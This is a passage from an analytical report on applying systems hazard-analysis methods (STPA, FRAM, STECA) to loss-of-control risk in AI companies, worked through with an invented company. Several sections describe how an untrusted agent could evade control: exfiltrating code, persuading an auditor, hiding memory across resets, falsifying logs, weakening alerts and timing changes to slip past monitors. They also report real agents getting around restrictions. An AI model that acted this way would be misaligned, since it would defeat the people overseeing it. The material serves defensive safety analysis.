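The two are connected. A working stop command forms a balancing loop, since unauthorised changes set off alerts, the alerts lead to a stop, and the stop ends the changes. If the alerts are missing or late, the company loses that balancing loop, but finding this doesn't establish whether anything is accelerating. More information can even make matters worse. If the company doubled its alerts to 60 an hour without adding reviewers, the wait for review would reach three hours after an hour and a half.

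The results of an STPA are still a list. An analyst can trace each scenario to an unsafe command, the command to a hazard, and the hazard to a loss, but this chain would not record that H2 makes H1 more likely. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) acknowledge a related limit in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*: their diagram of a path to loss of control may show only the last part of a longer path, because the control system is itself a loop.

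### Joining scenarios into a loop

An analyst can recover the missing connections by adding two columns to the list of scenarios, one for the conditions each scenario requires and one for the conditions it leaves behind. If one scenario leaves behind conditions that another requires, there may be a link from the first to the second. If the second also leaves behind conditions that the first requires, the two may form a loop.

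| Scenario | Needed beforehand | What happens | Left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management raises the limit on agents (H2) | Few stopped runs in the weekly report | Management takes this as a sign of safety and lets engineers start more runs | More alerts an hour |
| The team sends its stop commands too late (H1) | More alerts than the team can check | Runs end before anyone reads their alerts | Few stopped runs in the weekly report |

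Together, the two scenarios form a reinforcing loop. More runs produce more alerts (positive), and more alerts lead to fewer stops in time (negative). Management allows more runs when fewer are stopped, so that link is also negative, and the product of the three signs is positive. The weekly report to management is accurate, but a week without stopped runs could mean either that the agents behaved well or that the team fell behind. Adding the average wait for each alert to the report would let managers tell the difference.

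In terms of the six hazards, the first half of the loop is the familiar link from automated research to weakened oversight (R→O). The second half is the reverse link (O→R), which is missing from the matrix of nine links. Adding it would put weakened oversight in the same loop group as capability gain, automated research and competitive pressure, so the company would have to estimate all four together.

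Barrett and colleagues give two reasons to take such a loop seriously. Following Leveson, they report that organisations often become complacent when nothing has gone wrong for a while, even though that may have been luck. They also describe people who know they should take an AI system offline but are unwilling to because they have come to depend on it. If the invented company's engineers could no longer meet their deadlines without the agents, the oversight team would stop fewer runs even with no queue.

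Matching two cells in a table only identifies candidate links, and each one still needs evidence. The company could check whether management has approved more agents after quiet weeks. If approvals don't depend on the number of stopped runs, the loop is broken at that point. The analyst also has to limit the search, since 90 scenarios would have 8,010 ordered pairs. The analyst could reasonably start with scenarios that share a controller or a report, as these two share the weekly report.

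An STPA of the company alone can include competitive pressure as a cause of bad decisions. But rivals' decisions lie outside the boundary the analyst drew, so the analysis won't contain the scenarios in which that pressure arises.

### An untrusted agent inside an AI company

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) is the most detailed application of STPA to this kind of system. It analyses a language-model agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and can read and change sensitive code. The agent can also use a web browser, and the company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent, so the danger is that the agent sends the code outside the company. Mylius took this scenario from a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) that Korbak and colleagues sketched earlier in 2025.

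His control structure has 14 entities, all inside the company except the internet. The "blue team" maintains the safeguards and can shut the agent down. A weaker but trusted model and a second copy of the agent both check the agent's work for signs of trouble, though the copy might collude with the original. Suspicious work goes to a human auditor or to another trusted model that can rewrite it. A layer of software passes tasks and results between them and resets the agent's memory.

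Mylius lists six losses and 18 hazards, then follows one loss, that of intellectual property, and one hazard that could lead to it, an agent sending out sensitive data. He shows 15 unsafe control actions for four commands but doesn't give a total. His numbering implies at least 24 commands, so the full list would have about 90 unsafe control actions if the other commands produced them at the same rate. He develops one scenario for each of four unsafe control actions.

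| Unsafe action | Scenario | Some of the causes |
|---|---|---|
| The blue team delays a shutdown after the agent tries to send out code | Competitive or economic pressure to finish important research | Security staff lack authority; the team believes that closer monitoring will be enough |
| A memory reset leaves some of the agent's memory intact | A software bug | Too little testing; nothing checks that the reset worked |
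| The auditor's answer is that malicious work is trustworthy | The agent has persuaded the auditor | The agent can communicate with the auditor; nobody checks the auditor's decisions |
| The agent uses files to keep information across resets | It makes small changes in places where it has permission to write | File permissions are too broad; the code check misses the pattern |

The first scenario contains a loop that Mylius doesn't draw. One of its causes is that security staff lack authority over research managers, and one of its consequences is a precedent that business priorities can override security. That precedent would presumably weaken the authority of security staff further, making the next delay more likely. The cause and the consequence are in the same row, so an analyst with the two extra columns would notice the connection at once. The scenario also gives a plausible mechanism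 for the link from competitive pressure to weakened oversight (P→O), though an imagined case adds no evidence that the link exists.

Two of the four unsafe actions arguably belong in the fourth step, because the memory reset is a correct command that fails and the auditor's answer is false information. The findings are no less useful for this, but two analysts could report different numbers of unsafe actions for the same system because they sorted them differently.

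Mylius compares his results with the earlier safety case only in general terms. He argues that his analysis made explicit several causes that the safety case should address, and that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss. But the safety case was a sketch that Korbak and colleagues didn't intend to be complete, and no second group analysed the same system by another method. A good workshop might also have identified the persuaded auditor. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might reach similar results.

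Mylius also notes that companies may find STPA slow, lack trained staff or object that it depends on judgement. He cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found a set of defects. Finding them earlier would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, and one of the two people who reported it, Thomas, helped to develop STPA. Mylius recommends that AI companies run a small pilot, with one or two people and one threat, and count the new scenarios it produces. His own analysis covers only the period when the agent is in use, and he calls for a trial on a real system with information from its developers.

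### Parts that change roles

Rismani and colleagues had already tried STPA on three real uses of AI, none of which involved an agent like the one in Mylius's analysis. They chose systems that differ in how they work and in how much people control them:

- In the Netherlands, a linear regression model estimates whether a premature baby is about to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and a doctor decides what to do.
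- In Canada, researchers are developing a program that learns how much insulin to give a person with diabetes and delivers it without a human decision.
- Artists use image generators to plan videos.

The information behind the three analyses varied a good deal. For the sepsis model, the lead researcher relied mainly on one meeting and a published paper. For the insulin program, she met two specialists monthly for eight months. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with 15. She drew three control diagrams for each system, covering different stages of its development and use.

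The diagrams showed that the same component can be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another. The sepsis warning is only information if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the model in effect controls the doctors.

From these cases, Rismani and colleagues developed a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which keeps the four steps but adapts each one to AI:

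- The losses include social harms, such as a loss of privacy or creative diversity, as well as injuries and poor performance.
- The control diagrams allow for components that change roles.
- The unsafe control actions include poor design choices and failures of communication between teams, as well as malfunctions.
- The loss scenarios cover systems whose abilities change after an update, or whose users find new purposes for them, before anyone revises the safeguards.

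The last addition matters most for hazard loops, because a company whose models help to build their successors will have to update its analysis often. But this addition doesn't trace how one change leads to the next. Rismani and colleagues also admit that commands and feedback are a poor way to describe some human relationships, such as joint decisions and social influence. For example, two reviewers may each approve a change because the other did, though neither controls the other. The results also depend on the analyst, so Rismani and colleagues suggest having several people do the analysis and comparing their lists.

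### AI that acts on its controllers

*Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay about Leveson's book of the same name, raises a harder problem for control diagrams. It was written by someone who worked on models of AI risk at the UK AI Security Institute in 2024 and now works at the Future of Life Foundation. The essay argues that any controller must be able to observe the process, understand what it observes, decide what to do, and act. Damage to any of these abilities weakens control. Most machines can't do such damage on purpose, but AI agents have increasingly general abilities and could "act back" on any level of the hierarchy meant to control them. They might do so because someone told them to or because they were pursuing goals that nobody intended.

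The essay gives examples for several levels.

| Level | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|
| Society | Spread propaganda; reduce people's economic or political power |
| Regulators and courts | Lobby; influence legal decisions |
| Research and development | Insert hidden access into code; sabotage work; replace staff who might have objected |
| Monitoring | Falsify logs; gain extra permissions; run copies of itself elsewhere |
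| Users | Deceive or coerce them |

The essay describes loss of control as a breach at one or more levels followed by escalation, often in a vicious cycle. In the invented company, an agent with extra permissions might weaken the monitoring, which would let it gain more permissions. Higher levels may respond too slowly to interrupt this. The essay quotes Leveson's warning that safety standards can take years to develop or change, and adds that this is especially serious in a field as fast-moving as AI. Feedback can also strengthen control, for example if AI tools help regulators understand new systems sooner.

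Such a cycle is possible, but the essay doesn't estimate how likely one is. Models have already gone beyond the limits their developers set, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face, but one breach isn't a series of escalations. Another fair objection is that people have always acted on their controllers, as when companies lobby regulators or employees mislead managers. Barrett and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because analysts have applied STPA to organisations in which one chief executive directs thousands of people who together know far more than the executive does. But they add that AI may differ in its speed and in how widely it can deceive. A dishonest employee can mislead a few colleagues in a week, whereas a thousand copies of a model could each write a misleading summary in a minute.

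Staff replacement is perhaps the most immediate item in the table, because it requires no hostile AI. If a company automates half its research team, it has fewer people who might notice a problem or report it to outsiders. Mylius suggests that language models could do more of the hazard analysis, which would save experts' time but also give AI another role in its own oversight.

### Whether a hierarchy can represent this

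A standard control diagram places the agent near the bottom, below the oversight team. The analyst can add arrows and controllers to show an agent that controls the team. This is the usual reply to the concern that the diagram seems to leave no room for such an agent, and it works better than it may first appear.

An agent can sometimes influence its overseers through arrows already in the control diagram. For example, it can send a misleading summary through the existing information channel to the oversight team, and the fourth step of STPA covers false information. Other kinds of influence require an arrow that the analyst forgot to draw. Mylius found the scenario in which the agent persuades an auditor partly by noticing that the two could communicate, even though no one had intended this as a means of control.

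In other cases, the agent takes on a new role. Suppose engineers at the invented company ask an agent to reduce false alarms, and it edits the alert settings. The agent now controls what the oversight team sees. The analyst can add an arrow from the agent to the alert system, label it "change alert settings", and apply the four types of unsafe action. One unsafe action would be making the alerts less sensitive while the oversight team has a backlog. The queue would shrink, which might please everyone, but the team would stop even fewer runs. The extra work is modest. With three groups of people above the agents, three new arrows would add only 12 questions.

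Researchers have done little of this work so far. Barrett and colleagues include a diagram of agents that subvert control, but their detailed analysis covers only a human controller and a system that contains an AI. It leaves out self-improving AI systems and agents that subvert control from outside the system.

They also raise the possibility that nobody could build an effective control structure for a very advanced AI. In their view, drawing the diagram may still be worthwhile, because it could show designers that they shouldn't build the system. The diagram would have to show accurately which commands the agent could ignore, but an arrow labelled "stop this run" looks the same whether or not the agent has to obey it. An analyst can test each arrow by assuming that the agent resists the command and working out what would happen next. For example, Barrett and colleagues describe an AI that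 tampers with the check on who is giving it orders, so that it can treat the real controller as an impostor.

Extra arrows show how an agent could weaken its controllers, but not how much or how quickly. If each edit to the alert settings hides only a few more problems, the effect might be negligible, or it might build up over a year until the team sees almost nothing. To tell which, an analyst needs a causal loop diagram with delays, or a simulation like the one for unreviewed code.

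The company also has to notice when its control diagram is out of date. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a procedure for reviewing changes before they weaken the safeguards. Giving an agent permission to edit alert settings should require such a review, even if the engineer who grants it only wants fewer false alarms.

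## Looking for hazards that arise without any failure

An engineer who lets an agent edit alert settings has usually made a reasonable decision, and so has a busy reviewer who skims a small change. An analyst could easily overlook these decisions because they break no rules and are almost always safe. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way of studying how such ordinary adjustments can combine to cause harm.

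Hollnagel's *FRAM* (2012) presents the method as part of resilience engineering, a school of safety research whose members argue that safety is more than the absence of failures. People at work rarely have exactly the time, staff and information that their procedures assume, so they adjust how they work. In *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (2018), Hollnagel treats these adjustments as both the reason work usually goes well and the reason it occasionally goes wrong. The analyst therefore begins by finding out how people do a job on a normal day, which may differ from how their managers imagine it.

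### Functions and couplings

A function is something that people or machines do to achieve a result, such as reviewing a code change. It has up to six aspects.

| Aspect | Meaning | Example: "review a code change" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | A submitted change |
| Output | The result | An approved or rejected change |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The automated tests have passed |
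| Resource | What it needs or uses up while it runs | Reviewers' attention |
| Control | What guides or limits it | Review rules; the monitor's risk score |
| Time | When it must happen, or for how long | Before the evening release |

A coupling arises wherever the output of one function is also an aspect of another, so the analyst doesn't draw arrows between functions. The review rules in the table must come from somewhere, so the analyst must add a function such as "write the review rules" and find out who does it. To keep the model from growing forever, the analyst stops at background functions, whose output should stay constant for the period under study. The functions that may vary are called foreground functions.

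A coupling is weaker than a link in a causal loop diagram because it has no sign. More submitted changes start more reviews, but the coupling doesn't show whether the reviews get better or worse. A coupling is also only a possibility until the right conditions occur. For example, the risk score can guide a review only if it arrives in time. FRAMily's *The FRAM Model Interpreter* describes software that works out which possible couplings become actual under given conditions.

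### How acceptable variation becomes harmful

The analyst next considers how each output can vary in timing (early, on time, late or missing) and in precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise). In FRAM, "acceptable" means the next function can use the output but has to adjust. For instance, a reviewer can make up for a vague description of a code change by reading the code more closely, but then has less time to review the next one.

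Timing can cause trouble in the same way. Suppose the invented company's monitor takes between 10 and 40 minutes to score an agent's session after it ends, and reviewers take between 20 minutes and two hours to approve the resulting change. Both ranges seem fine to the people who set them. But if the monitor takes 40 minutes and the reviewer takes 20, the change goes live 20 minutes before its risk score arrives. If every time within each range is equally likely and the two times are independent, this happens to about 7% of changes. If reviewers then halve their times to between 10 minutes and an hour, it happens to 30%, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

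Hollnagel calls this kind of combination functional resonance, by analogy with how small, repeated pushes can make a structure swing violently. Functional resonance can involve a feedback loop but doesn't have to, so the analogy could mislead someone looking for loops. Repeated pushes build on each other, whereas the late score only requires two functions to vary in an unlucky combination on the same day. The percentages go beyond what FRAM normally provides, since Hollnagel describes it as more qualitative than quantitative and knows of no generally accepted way to put numbers on variability.

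### An AI company assembled from public documents

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a 2026 workshop paper, Carlucci, Fillingham, Walpole and Kryś applied FRAM and two other methods to a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the changes AI makes in time to prevent serious harm.

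The researchers based the generic company on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with risk reports, descriptions of individual models, and laws such as SB 53. Some of this material is quite detailed. OpenAI reports that its monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with review about 30 minutes later, and Anthropic reports that its staff review roughly thirty summaries a week. The company has human review, monitoring and sandboxes (restricted environments for running code) because the researchers wanted to see whether serious risks remain despite such safeguards.

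Carlucci and colleagues considered fault trees, event trees and bow-ties but set them aside. In their view, these methods trace harm to the failure of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They also chose not to estimate probabilities, because there is no established way to break loss of control into steps and no catastrophic case to learn from.

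The researchers' objection to fault trees is a little too strong. An analyst could include "the risk score arrives after the merge" as an event in a tree, even though no part has failed. But drawing a tree is a poor way to discover that event, and a tree can't easily represent a safeguard that loosens slightly every month. The researchers didn't draw a tree for the same company, so they can't show what it would have missed.

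### Gaps in the published rules

*Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (Fleming, 2015) introduces Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method from air traffic management for analyzing systems that exist mainly on paper, and demonstrates it on a plan for US airspace. The analyst takes a written description of how the system is supposed to operate, works out who controls what, and looks for missing pieces. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) explains that STPA is more useful later, once designers have settled more of the details.

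AI companies already have working systems, but outsiders can see little more than the paper version, which makes STECA useful for a different reason. Carlucci and colleagues combined the published frameworks and laws into one description, with 15 controllers and 21 control relationships, and found about 50 questions of completeness or consistency. The public material covered monitoring and enforcement fairly well but was thinner on who makes the rules:

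- Nobody was named as responsible for four tasks: maintaining the policy on what a model may access, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents to the regulator.
- Access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated security tests and sandboxes all had someone or something to enforce them, but no named author of the rules they enforce. Reviewers check each code change, but they don't check what months of exceptions add up to.
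- A senior safety executive can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but no named counterpart can pause, restrict or reroute a model already in use if confidence in it drops.

The missing authority to withdraw a model is a narrower gap than it may sound. In the study's own table of controls, the same executive can restrict deployment as part of general decisions about scaling. A company may also have given someone that authority without publishing it, as the researchers acknowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, so someone could order at least that. But an outside auditor still can't tell from the documents who would withdraw a model outside working hours. That authority would complete a balancing loop, so an analyst shouldn't count on the loop without knowing who holds the authority.

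### A stop command that comes too late

For the STPA, the researchers reduced the company to three controllers: an oversight team, the engineers and the agent. They examined seven commands, including the oversight team's command to end the agent's run, which may come after the agent has produced something harmful.

Four of the study's 35 general scenarios lead to a late stop. In one, warnings sit unread in a queue. In the other three, the team has to wait for approval, the warning gets lost among routine data, or other automated systems pick up the agent's output before the stop arrives. Whether a delay is too long therefore depends on how soon the agent's change takes effect. Thirty minutes may be short enough for a change that waits a day for review, but not for one that goes live in 20 minutes.

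Two other scenarios look like parts of a loop that the researchers don't draw. After a safety failure, the team may start stopping runs too readily. Its colleagues may then lose trust in it because of the unnecessary stops, so it hesitates to stop the next run, and another failure becomes more likely. This would be a balancing loop with a delay, and the team could swing between stopping too many runs and stopping too few.

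### The cycle through the codebase

The FRAM model has four foreground functions: engineers assign and submit work, the agent writes code, reviewers and automated checks let changes in, and a monitor scores the agent's sessions. In the background, one function provides computers and another sets policies. Carlucci and colleagues found a cycle in the couplings:

1. The agent writes code and an explanation of it.
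2. An engineer submits both as a pull request.
3. Reviewers and automated checks approve the request, and the code joins the codebase.
4. The agent reads the codebase as context for its next task.

After many rounds, more of the tests and documentation reflect the agent's judgement. Suppose the agent tends to treat a certain permission check as unnecessary. It leaves the check out of its code and writes tests that don't look for it, so the tests don't catch the agent's bias.

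Suppose the agent leaves out a necessary check in 100 of every 1,000 changes. Tests written by people catch 90 of these omissions, so ten get through. The agent's own tests catch none. If the agent's tests replace half of the human ones, the remaining human tests catch only 45, and 55 get through.

That is more than five times as many flaws, but the agent still makes the same 100 mistakes. For a reinforcing loop, reading flawed code must also make the agent leave out the check more often. Suppose each flawed change in the codebase leads the agent to make three more attempts like it. With human tests, a tenth of those get through, so the loop gain is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and the effect dies out. With half of the tests replaced, 55% get through, so the gain is 3 × 0.55 = 1.65 and each round adds more flaws than the last until somebody notices. A change in the tests could turn a harmless loop into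 a dangerous one even if the agent's tendency to copy flaws stayed the same.

People also copy from the code around them, so the cycle is older than AI. But unlike different engineers, copies of one agent probably share the same bad habits.

Corrections can spread by the same route. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes an agent that follows a file of rules drawn from earlier code reviews. Each rule has a recorded origin and an owner, the engineer who accepted the original comment, so the company can trace a bad rule and remove it. A bias that the agent picks up from the codebase has no recorded origin or owner. The corrections also depend on people writing review comments, and people comment on a smaller share of changes as the number of changes grows.

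The study lists couplings that form other cycles, which it doesn't discuss. For example, engineers give the agent tasks and receive its code, and the monitor examines merged code and sends risk scores to reviewers. In a design structure matrix, all four foreground functions would fall into one loop group. Almost any organisation whose teams exchange work would give a similar result, so a cycle of couplings is only a reason to look for a reinforcing loop.

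### Safeguards that loosen together

The study calls another pattern "correlated control drift". Over several months, people grant exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the number of changes grows. Each decision makes sense, but the safeguards weaken together because the same pressures influence all of these decisions, such as a wish to work faster, weariness with false alarms and growing trust in the agent.

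Suppose a flaw has to get past four safeguards, each of which independently misses 10% of flaws. One flaw in 10,000 gets past all four. If each safeguard's miss rate rises to 20%, 16 in 10,000 do. Each safeguard's owner sees its miss rate double, but 16 times as many flaws now get past the whole set. Even more would get through if the safeguards also began to miss the same flaws.

This is a common cause, but not necessarily a loop. The company could test for a loop by restoring the deleted monitoring rules and changing nothing else. If people kept granting exceptions at the same rate, loose monitoring wasn't causing the exceptions. In the study's model, drift can't be a loop because policies have outputs but no inputs. But a real safety team receives monitoring results, and if it took a quiet month as a sign of safety, as management did with its weekly report, the drift would reinforce itself.

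The time span of the analysis also matters. Carlucci and colleagues treat policies as constant during a single coding task but have to move them to the foreground to describe the drift, so an analyst who modelled only one afternoon would miss it. Their FRAM model assigns policy to the safety team, leadership and security staff, although their STECA found no named author for several of the rules. A company with that gap might drift faster than the model suggests.

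The study reports two more patterns, neither of which requires a loop. In the first, upgrading the company's agent changes its behaviour overnight, but the monitor's settings still suit the old model. This suggests a direct link from capability gain to weakened oversight (G→O), which the six-hazard example lacks. Adding it wouldn't change the loop groups, because capability gain already affects oversight through automated research. In the second, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation of its code before reading the code. Even a careful reviewer may then check whether the code does what the agent intended, and forget to ask whether it should.

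### How far to trust the patterns

FRAM works best when analysts observe or interview people. Hollnagel suggests asking how time pressure affects their work and what they do when information is missing. A reviewer at the invented company might admit to approving small changes unread on Fridays, which no policy document would show. Carlucci and colleagues had only documents, so they modelled work as companies describe it. They haven't confirmed that any of the patterns occurs in practice, and they decline to rank them by likelihood or severity.

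The researchers also used language models. One generated about 250 loss scenarios for the STPA and another grouped them, and they used a model to suggest couplings and patterns for the FRAM analysis. They reviewed the results, but reviewing a list is a poor way to notice what it leaves out. They warn that using the models may have skewed which scenarios they considered, and they describe the results as candidates. To their credit, they report two patterns they discarded, one because the safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

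Two of FRAM's assumptions fit AI agents badly. By default, analysts assume that technology varies little and people vary a lot. The researchers had to override this default because an agent's output varies as much as a person's, but at machine speed. The second assumption, that nobody is working against the safeguards, is a harder problem. In the timing example, 7% of changes went live before their scores arrived. An agent that wanted to avoid scrutiny could submit its worst changes when reviewers were fastest, and a far higher share of those changes might go live before being scored.

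The study's sources include OpenAI's reports of agents that encoded data, split it up or called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions. The agents may only have been trying to finish their tasks, but an analyst can no longer assume that bad combinations are accidental. For such an agent, it makes more sense to return to the control diagram and test each command on the assumption that the agent resists it.

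### Measurements that would settle the matter

Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies regularly measure monitoring coverage, the time from alert to intervention, the number of AI-written changes per reviewer, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of exceptions. The table below combines some of these measures with experiments a company could run using planted flaws.

| Pattern | What to measure | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
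|---|---|---|---|
| Late stop | Time from a harmful action to the stop, and from the action to its effect | Stops often come after the effect | Stops nearly always come first |
| Codebase cycle | The same agent's work on the same tasks, with flawed examples in the codebase left in or corrected | The agent repeats the flaw more often when the examples are left in | The examples make no difference |
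| Correlated drift | Exceptions, coverage and the share of planted flaws each safeguard catches, month by month | Several safeguards loosen over the same months | They hold steady, or loosen at unrelated times |
| Model upgrade | Share of planted flaws the monitor catches just before and just after an upgrade | The share drops at the upgrade | The share stays the same |
| Explanation read first | Planted flaws found by reviewers who see the explanation first, and by others who see it only after a first verdict | Reviewers who see it later find more | Both groups find about the same number |

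A company could run the experiment on explanations in a few weeks by assigning reviewers to the two groups at random. Detecting drift takes longer, because a single month's figures can't show a trend. A company that starts measuring after its safeguards have loosened will also mistake the looser level for normal.

Publishing all of these figures would be unwise because a list of sandbox exceptions would help an attacker. The study recommends that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. Current rules don't generally require companies to disclose such measurements, so for now an outside reviewer may have to ask for them.

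## Recording loops, choosing where to act and judging the analysis

A feedback loop that appears only in an analyst's diagram will have little effect on what managers do if they work from the risk register. The register therefore needs to include the loop and stay short enough that people keep reading it.

### Adding a loop to the register

Most of the new information can go on a separate sheet with one entry per loop. Each hazard's existing row then needs only three more columns, for incoming links, outgoing links and the number of any loop the hazard belongs to. Here are these columns for capability gain (G) and automated research (R) in the nine-link example, which omits the disputed link from misuse to competitive pressure (M→P).

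| ID | Incoming links | Outgoing links | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | R (+), P (+) | R (+), P (+), M (+) | L1, L2 |
| R | G (+) | G (+), O (+) | L1 |

L1 is the loop between capability gain and automated research, and L2 is the loop between capability gain and competitive pressure. Anyone who changes a score in row R will see "L1" beside it and can look up this entry.

| Field | Entry for L1 |
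|---|---|
| Links and signs | G→R (+) and R→G (+), so the loop is reinforcing |
| Delay | Days to weeks for G→R, months for R→G |
| Evidence grade | G→R partly measured, R→G reported; the loop as a whole, reported |
| Loop owner | Head of research; the head of model review may also call a review |
| Review trigger | A new model starts doing research work, or the share of research tasks that models lead has risen by ten percentage points since the last review |
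| What happens then | The owners of G and R revise their estimates together and tell the owners of P, O and M |

The loop gets the lower of the grades given to its two links because it exists only if both links do. The hazards keep their existing owners, and the loop owner brings them together when the trigger occurs. The head of research is the obvious choice for loop owner, since she decides how much work to hand to models. She also has the most to gain from concluding that nothing has changed, so someone else should be able to call a review.

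A good trigger is something people will notice without looking for it, so "when circumstances change" is too vague. The trigger also has to work faster than the loop. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose sharply within six months, so an annual review could have missed the whole rise.

### Choosing where to act

In the nine-link example, removing any single link can't break both loops, because L1 and L2 have no links in common. Both loops include capability gain, so slowing it weakens both. The table below uses the invented weights from the design structure matrix to show how much three of the hazards rise after a direct 10% rise in capability gain.

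| Action | Capability gain | Weakened oversight | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| Remove R→G | 10.6% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Remove P→G | 12.5% | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Remove R→G and P→G, which breaks both loops | 10.0% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| Halve every rise in capability gain | 5.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Remove G→M | 13.5% | 4.7% | 0.7% |

Halving every rise in capability gain, for example by training smaller models, leaves both loops intact but does more good than breaking them, partly because it also halves the original 10%. Removing G→M reduces misuse the most, although that link isn't in any loop. The company might come close to removing it by offering its strongest model only to customers it has vetted. But this wouldn't help oversight, so the choice depends on which harm the company most wants to prevent. Few real actions remove a link completely, so the figures for removed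 links are best cases.

Removing M→P from the ten-link version simplifies the diagram considerably by eliminating three of its five loops. But if M→P is negative, it is the only brake in the example. The company could remove it in practice by keeping misuse quiet, so that nobody called for a pause. If the link's weight is −0.3, removing it would nearly double the rise in competitive pressure and weaken oversight further. If misuse adds to the pressure instead, removing the link would help, so the company should determine the sign before acting.

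Breaking every loop in the ten-link version requires at least three cuts. A computer search for the fewest cuts would rate these two sets as equally good:

- R→G, P→G and M→P
- R→G, P→G and O→S

With the same weights, misuse rises by 4.5% if the company removes M→P and by 4.0% if it removes O→S. Oversight weakens by 3.5% in the first case and 2.9% in the second. Removing O→S stops unreviewed flaws from leading to breaches and leaves the brake in place.

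### Safeguards that create links

A safeguard can add a link as well as remove one. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) examined 62 hazard analyses and found that the safeguards they recommended tended to add to the department's workload. Extra work can cause errors when the people who do it are already short of time.

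Suppose the invented company's models write 100 code changes a week, its reviewers can do 100 reviews a week, and each review catches 80% of the flaws in a change. With one review per change, the company catches 80% of all flaws. If it then requires two independent reviews per change, the reviewers catch 96% of the flaws in each change they review, but they have time for only 50 changes. If deadlines force the company to merge the other 50 unread, it catches only 48% of all flaws.

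Slowing capability gain could also put the company under more competitive pressure if rivals keep going and it falls behind. With the invented weights, a direct rise of about 5% in competitive pressure would cancel the benefit to oversight from halving every rise in capability gain. Misuse would still be about half what it would have been without the slowdown.

To find such side effects, the company can also record in the mitigation column whose time or what information each safeguard uses, and which other hazard depends on that time or information. The double review uses reviewers' time, and the hazard that depends on that time is weakened oversight, which the review was supposed to reduce.

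### What each method is good for

The table below includes one method that the invented company hasn't used, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Analysts start with the parts of a system, list the ways each could fail, and work out the effects. They usually score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) show a weakness of this scoring in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. In their analysis of a car's collision-avoidance system, an attack that impersonates a measuring device gets the highest score for severity but only 15 points out of 125 overall, because they judged it very unlikely.

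| Method | Question it answers | Treatment of loops | Data needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk register | Who is responsible for each risk? | None without extra fields | Scores, owners, mitigations | Owners score related risks as if they were independent |
| FMEA | What happens if this part fails? | None; it traces effects from a part to the whole system | A list of parts and functions; scores | A rare disaster gets a low score |
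| Fault tree | Which combinations of causes produce this event? | The analyst has to solve or cut them first | A probability for each basic event | Deleting a real cause in order to break a loop |
| Design structure matrix | Which hazards have to be estimated together? | Finds every loop group | An answer for each ordered pair; weights if possible | Marking an indirect effect as a direct link |
| Causal loop diagram | Does a loop amplify a change or counteract it? | Draws them directly | A mechanism, sign and delay for each link | Including links because they sound plausible |
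| Dynamic Bayesian network | How likely is each hazard in each period? | Copies the hazards for each period | A probability for every combination of causes | Filling the tables with guesses |
| Stock-and-flow simulation | How much, and how soon? | Runs them step by step | Amounts, rates and delays | Mistaking an illustration for a forecast |
| STPA | How could a command be unsafe or have no effect? | Shows control loops; loops among hazards need extra columns | Who commands whom, and what information comes back | Treating every scenario as equally urgent |
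| FRAM | How could ordinary variation combine into harm? | Shows cycles of couplings, without signs | Observation of everyday work | Describing the work as managers imagine it |

STPA doesn't rank scenarios, so analysts have to do it themselves. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an STPA of a radiotherapy system, prioritized the scenarios that most interested the local department. These tended to resemble recent experiences or suggest a gap in the department's safeguards. The paper acknowledges that this method is subjective and that other departments can't rely on the same priorities. An AI company that ranked scenarios this way might concentrate on its most recent incidents.

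Koessler and Schuett advise AGI companies to use several techniques in any given situation and to ensure that the results affect decisions. Ensuring this is harder if three teams each produce a long report. One solution is to build the matrix for all the hazards and use a more demanding method only for the loops that matter most.

### Head-to-head studies

Several researchers have applied STPA and an older method to the same system. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, on a different system each time. Sulaman and colleagues had one person analyse the collision-avoidance system with STPA and another analyse it with FMEA, without looking at the earlier results. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation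 in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues ran three one-day workshops in which people from the mining industry tried four methods in turn.

| Study | Analysts | System | What they found | Overlap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulkhaleq and Wagner | 21 students in three groups | Train doors, anti-lock brakes, aircraft collision warnings | Average share of all reported safety requirements: fault trees 23%, FMEA 33%, STPA 44% | The shares don't show it | Fault trees 88 minutes, FMEA 94, STPA 116 |
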